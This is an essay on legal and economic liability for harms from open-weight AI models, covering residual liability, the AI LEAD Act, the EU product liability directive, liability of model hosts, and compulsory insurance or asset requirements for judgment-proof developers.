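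Companies have similar reasons to avoid creating other kinds of evidence. According to Ramakrishnan, safety test results can help a company prove that it was careful, but they can also show that it knew of a danger, which may lead to punitive damages. He compares this to lawsuits over toxic substances. Regulators press the makers of many other dangerous products to test them, but AI developers mostly have no such regulator. Moonshot's published measurements illustrate the legal risk, because they would show a court how much hacking ability the company knew was left in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

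Nobel and colleagues stress that a developer can publish weights, training data, code and documentation in any combination, so openness is not a single scale. Publishing the weights makes it harder for a victim to prove which model caused an injury, while publishing the data and test results makes it easier to prove that the developer was careless. A company that publishes only its weights is therefore better protected in a lawsuit than a research institute that publishes everything, though the institute does more for outside researchers.

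### A model of the choice between open and closed

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between open and closed release as a game between two companies. One has a general-purpose model, and the other may fine-tune it for a special task. A regulator first sets an openness threshold, θ, and a penalty, p, for models below it. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue, the developer chooses a level of openness between 0 and 1, and the other company decides how much to spend on improving the model. The penalty represents the cost of rules that exempt open models, such as some documentation duties in the EU's AI Act.

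For a developer that would otherwise keep its model closed, meeting the threshold becomes worthwhile once the penalty reaches the following amount:

p = θ × [α₁ × (δ − ε − c) + α₀]

Here α₀ is the original model's performance, α₁ is its performance after fine-tuning, δ is the developer's share of the revenue, ε is the developer's gain in reputation from openness, and c is the cost of running the model, which open release passes on to users. The right-hand side is the developer's net loss from opening the model, which is the lost revenue plus the cost of preparing the release, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting.

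The results depend mainly on how good the original model is. If it is weak, a suitable penalty can lead a developer to open it when it otherwise would not, and both the developer and the company that fine-tunes the model end up better off because fine-tuning improves it so much. If the original model is strong, the developer loses sales by opening it, so regulation can at best shift some of the gains to the fine-tuning company. If the threshold is high and the penalty too small, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which costs both companies money. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer doesn't release the model at all.

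Qiu and colleagues leave out accidents and damages, and they generally assume that more openness is good, though they say a regulator must also consider safety. Expected damages could easily be added to the formula. If opening a model raised the developer's expected damages by $200,000, as under negligence in the example above, the penalty would have to be $200,000 higher to have the same effect. Under strict liability in that example, opening the model would lower expected damages by $600,000, so the developer might open it without any penalty. Stricter liability could therefore lead rich companies to release more models openly, the opposite of the chilling effect, if victims could rarely prove which model was responsible. Which effect occurs depends largely on the evidence victims have.

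### Small firms and dangerous work

Even when liability discourages a rich supplier, someone else may still cause the harm. The best-known evidence comes from *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990), which considered industrial risks such as exposure to substances that make workers ill many years later. The damages are large, and the delay gives companies time to avoid paying them, for example by leaving the dangerous work to a small separate company that will have little money, or will no longer exist, when the claims arrive.

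Ringleb and Wiggins tested this with a regression analysis of small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules, which they date to the early 1970s, to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that divestiture may be a significant problem. The evidence is indirect, because counts of new firms don't show why people founded them. Other things also changed in those years. For example, the federal government began regulating workplace safety in 1971, which could have affected large and small firms differently.

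Later findings are more mixed. *Growing Out of Trouble?* examines how companies responded when scientists identified new carcinogens to which their workers had been exposed. The companies, especially those with weak finances, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses. A company that grows this way has more assets for victims to pursue. Economists comparing chemical spills across American states found that strict liability made no difference to the number of spills of some solvents once they allowed for the number and type of factories, but it seemed to matter for acids, ammonia and chlorine.

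### Whether the same thing would happen with models

A manufacturer can hand a dangerous task to a small contractor that can afford to do it, but a small company could train a strong model only with a richer company's money and computers. A court could then ask whether the richer company had itself been careless, as it could with a parent company that published a model through a subsidiary. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also void any contract that forces others to cover a frontier developer's liability.

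Altering a model, on the other hand, is cheap enough for almost anyone, as the celebrity models on Civitai showed. Hobbyists were already doing this work for fun, status or their own use, so liability did not push it onto people without money. Suing rich developers would therefore affect the base models hobbyists start from more than the number of hobbyists.

Many of the altered models that 10a Labs traced descend from Meta's or Google's weights. If those companies stopped publishing weights, existing copies would still circulate, and newer models would increasingly come from Chinese laboratories, from which American victims would usually find it harder to collect. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half.

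Whether this displacement makes things worse depends on how many users switch and how careful the new supplier is. Suppose a company has tested its model and reduced the chance of a $10 million loss to 1 in 2,000. If all its users switched to an untested substitute, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. Assuming risk is proportional to use, withdrawing the tested model would reduce expected harm only if fewer than half of its users switched. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards is more likely to look for a substitute than a clinic that wants translations, so the harmful uses may be the ones that continue.

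Displacement is a stronger objection to strict liability than to negligence, because a careful company can avoid liability under negligence without withdrawing its model. It would still have some reason to withdraw if it expected juries to make mistakes or trials to be expensive. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a legal scheme, designed at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and based on medieval English animal law, that separates AI systems with an accountable owner from those without one. The scheme treats a low-risk open model that thousands of people have copied and altered like a fox, which people mostly tolerated because nobody owned or controlled it. It treats dangerous systems with no owner like wolves, which people hunted down. A dangerous open-weight model would fall into the second group, but nobody can find and delete every copy.

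## Making a reachable party pay

The developer of the base model, the host that stored the altered version and the companies whose tools the friends used may all have more money than the friends. The patient could collect from one of them if the law imposed residual liability, which is a duty to pay the part of a judgment that the party first liable cannot pay. That liability would reduce such injuries only if the richer party could help prevent them.

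### A manufacturer that covers the shortfall

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked when the maker of a dangerous product, such as a gun, should pay for harm that its customers do to strangers. In their model, manufacturers compete on price and safety, customers can see how safe each product is, and both sides can spend money to make an injury less likely. If customers can pay for all the harm they cause, the manufacturer should pay nothing, because customers will use the product carefully, pay extra for safer designs, and buy only as much as is worth its full cost.

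Customers who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care, want cheap and dangerous products, and buy too many of them. Hay and Spier proved that if such customers are all alike, the best form of strict liability makes the customer pay first and the manufacturer pay the rest. If the damage is D and the customer's assets are a smaller sum A, the manufacturer owes D − A. Customers still take too little care, because they can lose only A. But the manufacturer has the right incentive to make the product safer, and it raises its price to cover the shortfall it expects to pay, so people whose use isn't worth the risk stop buying. Hay and Spier note that the results are similar if customers are rich but courts are unlikely to hold them responsible, which is closer to the case of a stranger who can't be traced.

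The rule can do damage when customers differ. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and there are 100 possible buyers. Ninety-nine value it at $12.99 and harm nobody. The other values it at $310.01 and causes $300 of harm. If only customers are liable and none has any money, the product sells for $10, everyone buys it, and society is $296.02 better off. If the manufacturer has to cover the harm, it must charge $13 to break even, one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They drop out, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful buyer is left. Society's gain falls to one cent. The rule works much better when harmful buyers are the first to leave as the price goes up.

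### A supplier that charges nothing

In this economic model, much of the effect of residual liability comes through price, and suppliers of open weights usually charge nothing. Suppose a developer expects to pay $400,000 for harm that users of its model cannot cover, and a million people will download the model. A price of 40 cents per download would cover the cost, but an open licence lets the first buyer give copies to everyone else, so the developer could not collect from the rest. It can bear the whole cost, keep the model closed or not release it at all. Residual liability slightly reduces the number of gun users, but with open weights it affects all users at once, including the clinics that would have used the model for translation.

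Liability gives a developer an incentive to make its product safer even if the product is free. If the developer of the base model had to cover the friends' $4 million judgment, it would spend $20,000 on a precaution that cut the chance of injury from 2% to 1%, because this would save it nearly $40,000 on average. In Hay and Spier's model, though, customers cannot undo the manufacturer's precautions. If the friends could remove the precaution with an afternoon of fine-tuning, so that it cut the chance only from 2% to 1.9%, it would save the developer less than $4,000 on average, and the developer would not take it. The precautions that residual liability could encourage are those that survive fine-tuning, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

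The developer of an open-weight model also has no contract with the friends and never meets them, whereas a gun maker can choose its dealers and set terms for them. The developer could sue the friends for reimbursement afterwards, but they still could not pay.

Hay and Spier leave open how far up the chain responsibility should go. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a bomb made from fertiliser and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck. They ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the rental firm should all have paid. The patient could likewise sue the base model's developer, the author of the fine-tuning tool, the host and the cloud company that rented computers to the friends. The case for liability is strongest against the developer, whose design choices affect how dangerous an altered version can be, and weakest against the cloud company.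 Hay and Spier add that residual liability is worth its legal costs only if the uncollected sums are large.

### American sellers that stand in for a missing manufacturer

Many US states already have a version of residual liability for shops. Legislatures thought it harsh to hold a shop strictly liable for a defect it had no part in, so they passed "innocent seller" statutes, which release the shop if the victim can sue the manufacturer instead. Several of these statutes make the shop liable again if the manufacturer can't pay or can't be reached.

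In Illinois, a seller can name the manufacturer in an affidavit. Once the manufacturer has answered the suit, the judge dismisses the strict liability claim against the seller, unless the seller helped design the product, knew of the defect or created it. The victim can have the seller reinstated if the manufacturer no longer exists, is beyond the reach of Illinois courts or cannot pay a judgment. In Texas, the seller can be liable if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. In Washington, the seller can also be liable if it is highly probable that the victim could not enforce a judgment against any manufacturer, which would cover a company whose assets are all in Beijing.

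These statutes give a shop a reason to buy from manufacturers that are solvent and easy to sue. Shops can respond because they choose their stock, can ask for proof of insurance, and can raise prices to cover the remaining risk. But a model host accepts almost any upload and charges nothing for downloads. To use one of these statutes against a host, the patient would have to show that the host is a seller, which raises the question of commercial distribution again.

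### Amazon and its third-party sellers

The nearest American precedents for hosts are suits over goods that other merchants sold through Amazon. In Plaintiff Magazine's *Bolger v. Amazon*, a lawyer for injured people explains that victims sued Amazon because the merchants are often in countries such as China, where they are effectively judgment-proof.

In *Bolger* (2020), the California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and burned the woman who bought it. According to Proskauer's *Another Court Gets on Hover Board with Online Marketplace Liability*, Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, taken the payment and shipped it in its own packaging.

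*Loomis* (2021) went further, because Amazon never had the product in its possession. The buyer ordered a hoverboard from a merchant on Amazon, and she said it was defective and injured her. Justia's *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* records that the appeal court overturned a ruling in Amazon's favour and followed *Bolger*. Snell & Wilmer's *E-Commerce Marketplace Liability* lists the three things the court looked for: a financial benefit from the sale, a role integral to the business of selling the product, and a substantial ability to influence how it was made or distributed. CaseyGerry (2021), a plaintiffs' law firm, reports that Justice John Wiley argued in a concurring opinion that Amazon's liability served the wider goals of tort law.

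The law professor Eric Goldman objected, in *California Court Holds Amazon Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items Amazon Didn't Fulfill*, that every online marketplace deals with the customer, takes and passes on the order, collects the money and keeps a percentage. His objection may be fair to marketplaces like eBay, but it suggests that hosts of free models would avoid strict liability. Hugging Face collects no money for a hobbyist's model, though it does help distribute the model and has some influence over distribution because it can remove it. Civitai is more exposed, because its users can buy a site currency and spend it on tips and commissions.

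Courts in other states have sided with Amazon. Goldman mentions another hoverboard case, under Illinois law, that Amazon won. In 2020 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled for Amazon in a suit over a teenager who died after taking caffeine powder that a friend had bought on the site. The Texas case is the most discouraging for victims of unreachable suppliers. A toddler swallowed the battery from a remote control that a Chinese merchant had sold through Amazon, and the merchant did not respond to the lawsuit. Texas law keeps sellers liable in this situation, but in 2021 the state's Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the remote control. A host never owns the models it stores either, so under this reading a Texas court would release it without considering whether the uploader could pay.

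### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply a similar idea by creating a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee as of June 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

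The bill distinguishes developers, who design, produce, own or substantially modify an AI system, from deployers, who use or operate one for themselves or for others. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises. They would also be strictly liable for systems that are unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse them in foreseeable ways. Deployers would normally be liable only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

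Under Section 302, a court may hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The deployer can be dismissed from the suit only if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can satisfy any likely judgment. A deployer that pays can seek reimbursement from the developer but may be unable to collect it.

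Making a reachable party pay would work well when that party is a business that builds a product on someone else's free model. Suppose an American company can choose between Amazon's Ergo and a Chinese model whose developer no court can reach, and each carries a 1% chance of a $4 million injury that is the developer's fault. If the company chose Ergo, Amazon would pay for the injury. With the Chinese model, the company would expect to pay $40,000 itself, so it would choose that model only if it were worth $40,000 more. The company can also pass this cost on to its customers, so the price of its product would reflect the risk of injury even though the model is free.

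The bill's rule for shifting liability would not help the patient, because it moves liability only from developer to deployer, never up from the friends to the company whose model they altered. The friends count as developers if their retraining was a substantial modification, and the only deployer below them is the stranger. The company could still be liable for its own part. The bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Many open licences authorise changes in general terms, and nearly every developer of open weights anticipates fine-tuning. A developer whose licence forbids removing the safeguards would have a better defence than one whose licence allows everything. The bill has no exception for free or open-source releases.

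Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making a system available there. The Attorney General would keep a public list of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer without an agent from deploying its system. This would remove the kind of delay that held up Spin Master. But the agent would not have to pay anything, and an order against a laboratory that had already published its weights would come too late.

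### The European order of defendants

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules, has a longer list of people who must stand in for a manufacturer. Its no-fault rules cover software and treat a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

| Defendant | When liable | Possible example for an open-weight model |
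|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whenever its product is defective | Mistral, for a model it releases as part of its business |
| Maker of a defective component | When a manufacturer has built the component into a product | A commercial developer whose model runs inside a medical app |
| Person who substantially modifies a product | When that person then supplies it commercially | A company that sells a fine-tuned version |
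| Importer | When the manufacturer is outside the EU | A European company that brings a Chinese model to market |
| Authorised representative | When the manufacturer is outside the EU | The agent that a foreign developer appoints under EU law |
| Fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and ships goods | When the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Doubtful for files |
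| Distributor | When the victim cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor fails within a month of the victim's request to name one, or to name its own supplier | A company that resells the model, and possibly a host |
| Online platform where consumers buy from traders | On the same terms as a distributor, but only if it leads consumers to think the product comes from the platform or from a trader it controls | Rarely a host |

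The victim can demand the full amount from any liable party, and whoever pays can try to recover it from the others. No contract or licence can limit the victim's rights. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover a loss of privacy alone, so a woman whose face appears in a fake nude would need a medical diagnosis of psychological harm to claim. The clinic could not claim for its locked computers, though the patient could claim for the injury.

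Importers and representatives solve the problem of a distant developer. A physical product usually needs somebody in Europe to take delivery, but a model may have no importer, because each user downloads it directly from a foreign site. A representative is more likely, because the EU's AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint one for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, even if they publish the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro may well be in that category. Anyone who takes the job would want Moonshot to cover the risk in advance.

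The order in which defendants can be sued helps much less when the manufacturer cannot pay. A European distributor escapes liability by naming a manufacturer in the EU, even a bankrupt one, whereas an Illinois seller would be brought back into the suit.

The European Union directive is much more useful to people harmed by a model's dangerous medical advice than to victims of an attacker who used a model. Under its preamble, misuse is foreseeable if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and the examples given are a distracted worker and a child. A program that writes malicious software for a criminal is not obviously defective in this sense. If a court did find a defect, the crime would not reduce the supplier's liability, because the directive rules out reductions for the acts of third parties.

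The rules on evidence should help both kinds of victim. Courts can order a defendant to disclose documents and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect or its causal link to the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. The preamble's example is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system, which is the problem Weil thinks negligence law cannot overcome. But neither presumption would help the patient prove that the stranger used the friends' model rather than another.

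### Free software and the companies that build on it

The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is supplied outside a commercial activity. The activity is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or requires personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free release can also be commercial, since the directive covers products that a business gives away. As under the American test, the directive probably covers Amazon's Ergo but not the three friends' model. It normally doesn't cover non-profit institutes either.

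Open-weight models do not clearly meet the directive's definition of free software. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU site on public digital services, the AI Act's exemption for open models refers to published weights, whereas the directive refers to source code that people can freely use, change and share. Moonshot's licence, which has special terms for large resellers, may not fit that description. This hardly matters for hobbyists, because the directive covers only products that reach the market through a commercial activity. A student who publishes a model is therefore not liable under it, even if the licence is restrictive.

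A company that builds non-commercial free software into a product and sells it is liable for defects in the software, and the original author is not. Suppose a German firm puts a research institute's model into a medical app and the model gives a patient a dangerous dose. The patient can sue the firm without proving fault, and the firm cannot recover the money from the institute under the directive. Ramakrishnan's hobbyist, who put a flawed model into a free app, would not be liable under this rule, but a business that did the same would be. It is sensible to hold the firm liable because it chose the model, can test it for the one purpose it will serve, and can include the cost in the price of its app. If the software comes from a small business that sells it, the two companies can agree that the larger one will not seek reimbursement.

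The liability of a commercial developer whose model someone else has altered is less clear. A person who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer, and Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on one's own data could count as such a modification. The friends did not act commercially, so they do not become manufacturers. The patient would then turn to the developer of the base model, which can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the model.

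The directive withdraws that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, and it defines control to include modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". A victim could argue that an open licence gives this consent. The developer would answer that permitting everyone to modify a model does not give it control over any of them, and that the preamble describes modifiers as responsible for changes outside the original maker's control. The victim's argument fits the directive's definition better, although the developer's is closer to the ordinary meaning of "control". If courts accept the victim's argument, the directive will impose something close to Hay and Spier's residual liability on commercial developers of open weights, and licences that forbid the removal of safeguards will become much more common.

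### When nobody on the list can pay

Article 8(5) deals with victims who get nothing because nobody on the list can be liable, or because the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist. It allows, but does not require, member states to use existing compensation schemes for particular sectors or set up new ones, "preferably not funded by public revenue". It is uncertain whether such a scheme could cover the friends' model, since the directive does not apply to non-commercial free software.

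Germany has left the matter for later. At a parliamentary hearing in April, the federation of consumer organisations said that if cases showed a need, the legislature should create a fund like the one that protects customers of bankrupt travel companies, and that the state should not pay for it (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026).

### National laws in December 2026

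The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026, and many countries will miss that deadline. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished and twelve more countries had draft laws. Germany, one of the twelve, published its act on 27 October. Thirteen states, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress at the start of November, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government said it would meet the deadline.

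A directive binds governments, so a victim in Spain cannot use it to sue a developer until Spain passes a law implementing it. Spanish judges must read their existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. If Spain is late, the victim may also have a claim against the Spanish government, which may then be the reachable party. In *Francovich* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that Italy could owe compensation to workers whose insolvent employers had not paid them, because it had not set up the guarantee scheme that a directive required.

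The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Large 4 and Ergo all came out in the six weeks before that date. If courts go by when a model was first published, not by each download, these models stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. A company that sells a substantially modified version next year will still be liable under the new rules.

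A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that the Bundestag extended court-ordered disclosure to third parties, including suppliers and software and service providers. This part of Germany's act may matter more to victims of open-weight models than the order of defendants, because a host that is not liable might still have to hand over what it knows about an uploader. If the host refuses, though, the court will not presume that the product was defective.

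National law still governs negligence claims. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, and members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Whether a host fits any of these roles

Hugging Face stores files and sends them to whoever asks, much as a warehouse does with goods. But the directive defines a fulfilment service provider in terms of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and courts would have to stretch these words to cover downloads. The provisions on platforms fit no better, because they concern sites where consumers make contracts with traders, and the three friends are not traders. Model pages also show the uploader's name, so few people would think Hugging Face had made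 the model.

Distributor is the most plausible role for Hugging Face. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who supplies a product in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Hugging Face is a company, and hosting models attracts customers for its paid services. But under the preamble, providing free software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market unless that happens "in the course of a commercial activity", and the preamble leaves unclear whether this means the uploader's activity or the host's. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software, is clearer. Its preamble, quoted in OSADL's *Does Open Source software fall under the requirements of the CRA?* (2026), states that the "sole act of hosting" does not in itself amount to putting software on the market.

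If Hugging Face were a distributor of Moonshot's models, a victim could ask it to name a responsible party in the EU. Naming Moonshot would not be enough, because Moonshot is in Beijing. Unless Hugging Face could name a representative, an importer or its own supplier, it would have to pay for harm caused by defects in Moonshot's models. A court that wanted to avoid this result could rely on EU rules for online services, which protect hosts from liability for what users store until the hosts know that it is illegal. The directive's preamble preserves this protection for platforms that act only as intermediaries.

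In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied it even when the victim had told the site about the harmful material, so American hosts have stronger protection than European ones. Weights that the friends uploaded look like information from somebody else, and a claim that the host should have screened or deleted them looks like an attempt to treat the host as their publisher.

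Section 230 has limits, however. In *Bolger*, the court rejected Amazon's Section 230 defence because the claim rested on Amazon's role in selling the battery, not on the text of the listing. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the parents' claim survived because it concerned a filter that Snap had designed. A host goes beyond storage when it runs a model on its own computers for paying customers or converts an upload into a more convenient format. Under the AI LEAD Act, running a model for others would also make the host a deployer, but storing the file probably would not. Hosts could still try to rely on Section 230, because the bill doesn't mention it.

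It is uncertain whether weights count as "information" under Section 230. To win a product liability claim, the victim's lawyers will argue that a model is a working machine, not expression, and the same argument helps them against a Section 230 defense. If the court treats the model as information, they will probably lose on both points.

### What hosts can check, and whom they would drop

A host can scan uploaded files for malicious code, read their names and descriptions, ask uploaders who they are, and respond to complaints. These checks catch suppliers who advertise what they are doing. Hugging Face had flagged only about one in six of the models without safeguards that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* covered, so it could do more at little cost. But an uploader who expected screening could leave the word "uncensored" out of the description.

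Testing how each model behaves would be more reliable but far more expensive. If a basic test cost $5 in computing, testing Hugging Face's two million models would cost $10 million, and models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost much more than $5 each. It would also be hard to separate harmful models from useful ones by testing, because the skills a model needs to attack a clinic also let it find and fix the clinic's weak points.

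Liability would therefore lead hosts to consider who uploaded a model. Suppose storing a model is worth v to the host, the chance that it leads to a judgment against the host is p, the damages are D, and the host can recover r from the uploader. The host keeps the model only if v exceeds p × (D − r). For a hobbyist's model, v might be $2, p one in a million, D $4 million and r zero. The host would expect to lose $4 to gain $2, so it would delete the model. If Google uploaded the same model with the same risk, r would be $4 million and the host would keep it.

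The strongest objection to making hosts pay is that small developers would lose their place on hosting sites because they are poor, even if their models were perfectly safe. Unaffiliated individuals account for about a third of downloads of newer models on Hugging Face. Like the harmless buyers in Hay and Spier's example, small developers would leave because the host couldn't tell them from the dangerous few. The dangerous few could still distribute their models elsewhere, since models that Hugging Face and Civitai delete often stay available through links on 4chan.

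A narrower duty to identify uploaders would avoid much of this. Both the Illinois statute and the European rule for distributors release an intermediary that can name somebody further up the chain. If legislators applied the rule to hosts and let them satisfy it by naming any verified uploader, hosts would collect names and addresses instead of testing models or turning poor developers away. Since 2023, US law has required online marketplaces to verify the identity and bank details of high-volume sellers, but it does not cover free uploads because its threshold is based on sales. The duty would burden people with good reasons for using a pseudonym, such as researchers in authoritarian countries, and some uploaders would give false names or move to other hosts. It would help victims of uploaders who have money but hide behind a username. It would not help the patient in the clinic case, who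 already knows who the three friends are.

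## Compulsory insurance and proof of assets

The patient in the clinic case knows who the three friends are and has a $4 million judgment that they can't pay. If the law had required the friends to buy liability insurance before they uploaded their model, an insurer would now owe the patient the money. The requirement could also have changed what the friends did before the release. An insurer that expects a 2% chance of a $4 million claim must charge at least $80,000 to break even. If the friends run the $20,000 test that cuts the chance to 1%, the insurer can charge $40,000, so the test saves them twice what it costs. If they can't afford either premium, they can't lawfully release the model.

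Through the premium, a supplier pays in advance for expected harm, including losses larger than its assets. The hobbyist with $50,000, whose model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, would pay a premium of $10,000 without the $500 test and $5,000 with it. Without insurance, the test was worth no more than $50 to the hobbyist. With insurance, a tested release costs the hobbyist $5,500, which equals its average cost to society, so the hobbyist publishes only if the release is worth more than that.

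This depends on the insurer knowing whether the hobbyist ran the test. If it can't tell, it has to charge $10,000 either way, and the hobbyist saves $500 by not testing. Economists call this moral hazard, the weaker incentive to be careful when someone else bears the loss. The requirement still does some good, because a release that used to cost the hobbyist about $50 in expected damages now costs $10,000. That will stop people who gain little from publishing a risky model, but it won't make the others more careful.

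### Why judgment-proof suppliers don't buy insurance

People with few assets have little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected loss is $1,000. A policy that pays out $1,000 costs $100 and raises the expected loss to $1,090, because the payout goes to the victim and the person still loses the remaining $9,900 if the harm occurs. For the hobbyist, a full policy would cost at least $5,000 and would remove an expected loss of $50 or less.

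Somebody who dislikes risk might still buy a small policy to protect their savings. Shavell points out that this could make them less careful, because fear of losing those savings may be their only reason to take care. He therefore mentions the option of banning liability insurance altogether. The law already forbids insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties. A ban would not help victims, though, and the three friends have too little to lose for it to change their behaviour.

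### Requiring assets instead

A government can also require people to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do something dangerous. Many laws combine this with compulsory insurance. Drivers, builders and hazardous waste companies often have to show that their assets and insurance together reach a set sum, so those with enough assets need no insurance and the rest insure the difference. Florida's hazardous waste law, quoted in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019), lets companies meet the requirement with cash, a trust fund, a bond, a bank's letter of credit, insurance or a guarantee from another company.

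A pure asset requirement works by excluding people who lack the assets. In the hobbyist's example, a supplier under strict liability needs $1 million for the test to be worth running. If the law allowed only suppliers with at least $1 million to publish such a model, all of them would test it. But students and volunteers with less could not publish, even if their models would do far more good than harm. Shavell proved that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm, because people who fall just short of full solvency behave almost as well as those who reach it. He also found that a requirement is worthwhile only if the average gain to people who engage in the activity is less than the harm they would be expected to cause if they took no care. He counts only their gains. For free models, users' gains should count too, which weakens the case for excluding poor suppliers.

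Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. Premiums that depend on care make people more careful, while an asset requirement has no such effect on the people it admits. When insurers can't observe care, either approach can be better, and Shavell gave an example of each.

In one example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain $5,000 from it and one-third would gain $15,000, so only the second group should take part. Requiring people to hold $50,000 in assets makes their expected liability at least $5,000, which is enough to discourage the first group, but it also bars anyone in the second group who has less than $50,000. If the law instead requires $100,000 of insurance cover, each person pays a premium of $10,000, equal to the expected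 harm. The first group then drops out, and anyone in the second group with at least $10,000 can take part.

In the second example, taking care requires effort worth $2,490 and cuts the chance of the $100,000 harm from 15% to 10%. People own either $20,000 or $50,000. Without insurance, the richer people take care because it saves them $2,500 on average. The poorer people don't, and they should stay out of the activity. An insurance requirement high enough to keep them out would force the richer people to buy cover too, at a premium of about $3,660. The richer people would then have at most $46,340 left to lose, and care would save them only about $2,320, so they would stop taking it. An asset requirement of $50,000 keeps the poorer people out without this side effect.

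The size of the problem depends on the kind of policy the law requires. Suppose a supplier of the hobbyist's model has $1.2 million. Without insurance it tests the model, because testing saves it $600 on average. If it had to buy a full $10 million policy from an insurer that couldn't check whether it had tested, it would have nothing to lose in an accident and would skip the test. If it could count its own assets toward the requirement and insure only the remaining $8.8 million, it would still lose everything in an accident. The premium of about $4,400 would reduce the amount at stake by less than half a percent, so it would still test. A law on open-weight models should therefore let suppliers count their own assets.

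### Precautions that limit the damage

In these examples, care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh studied care that makes an accident smaller. People take this kind of care either in full or not at all, depending on their assets. Ramakrishnan's developer, for instance, would give up $1 billion in profit for the cautious release only if it had at least $1.1 trillion in assets, even though that release could cause at most $1 trillion in damage.

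This leads to a harsher conclusion than Shavell's. When careless participants do enough harm, the best rule excludes everyone who is judgment-proof, and the asset requirement can be higher than the harm that careful participants would cause. Here it would be $1.1 trillion, which would rule out practically every developer. Kim and Koh found that letting people meet the requirement with insurance raises social welfare, and that the required sum should be at least as high as it would be for assets alone. At a fair price, insurance for $1.1 trillion would cost $11 billion, but that much coverage is 55 times the most that Trout thinks insurers could sell to one company.

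For the poorest participants, the result also depends on Kim and Koh's unusual assumption that the policy pays a fixed amount after any accident. A participant who limits the damage to less than that amount keeps the difference. A real liability insurer pays only the victim's actual loss, so to encourage care among these participants it would have to observe their precautions and lower their premiums accordingly.

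Trout summarises the two papers as suggesting that asset requirements may be better when the injurer controls the probability of an accident, and that insurance may be better when the injurer controls the accident's size. Shavell finds, more narrowly, that asset requirements can be better only if insurers cannot observe care. For open-weight models, what an insurer can find out about a supplier's care therefore matters more than which kind of precaution the supplier takes.

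### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on such requirements comes from the Texas oil and gas industry (Boomhower 2019, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*). Drillers are supposed to plug their wells with cement when they stop producing, because an open well can let oil and salt water into the groundwater. Many small firms went out of business without plugging their wells. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on oil and gas producers, usually because the firm had closed and had no assets, according to an earlier version of the study (Boomhower 2015, in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*).

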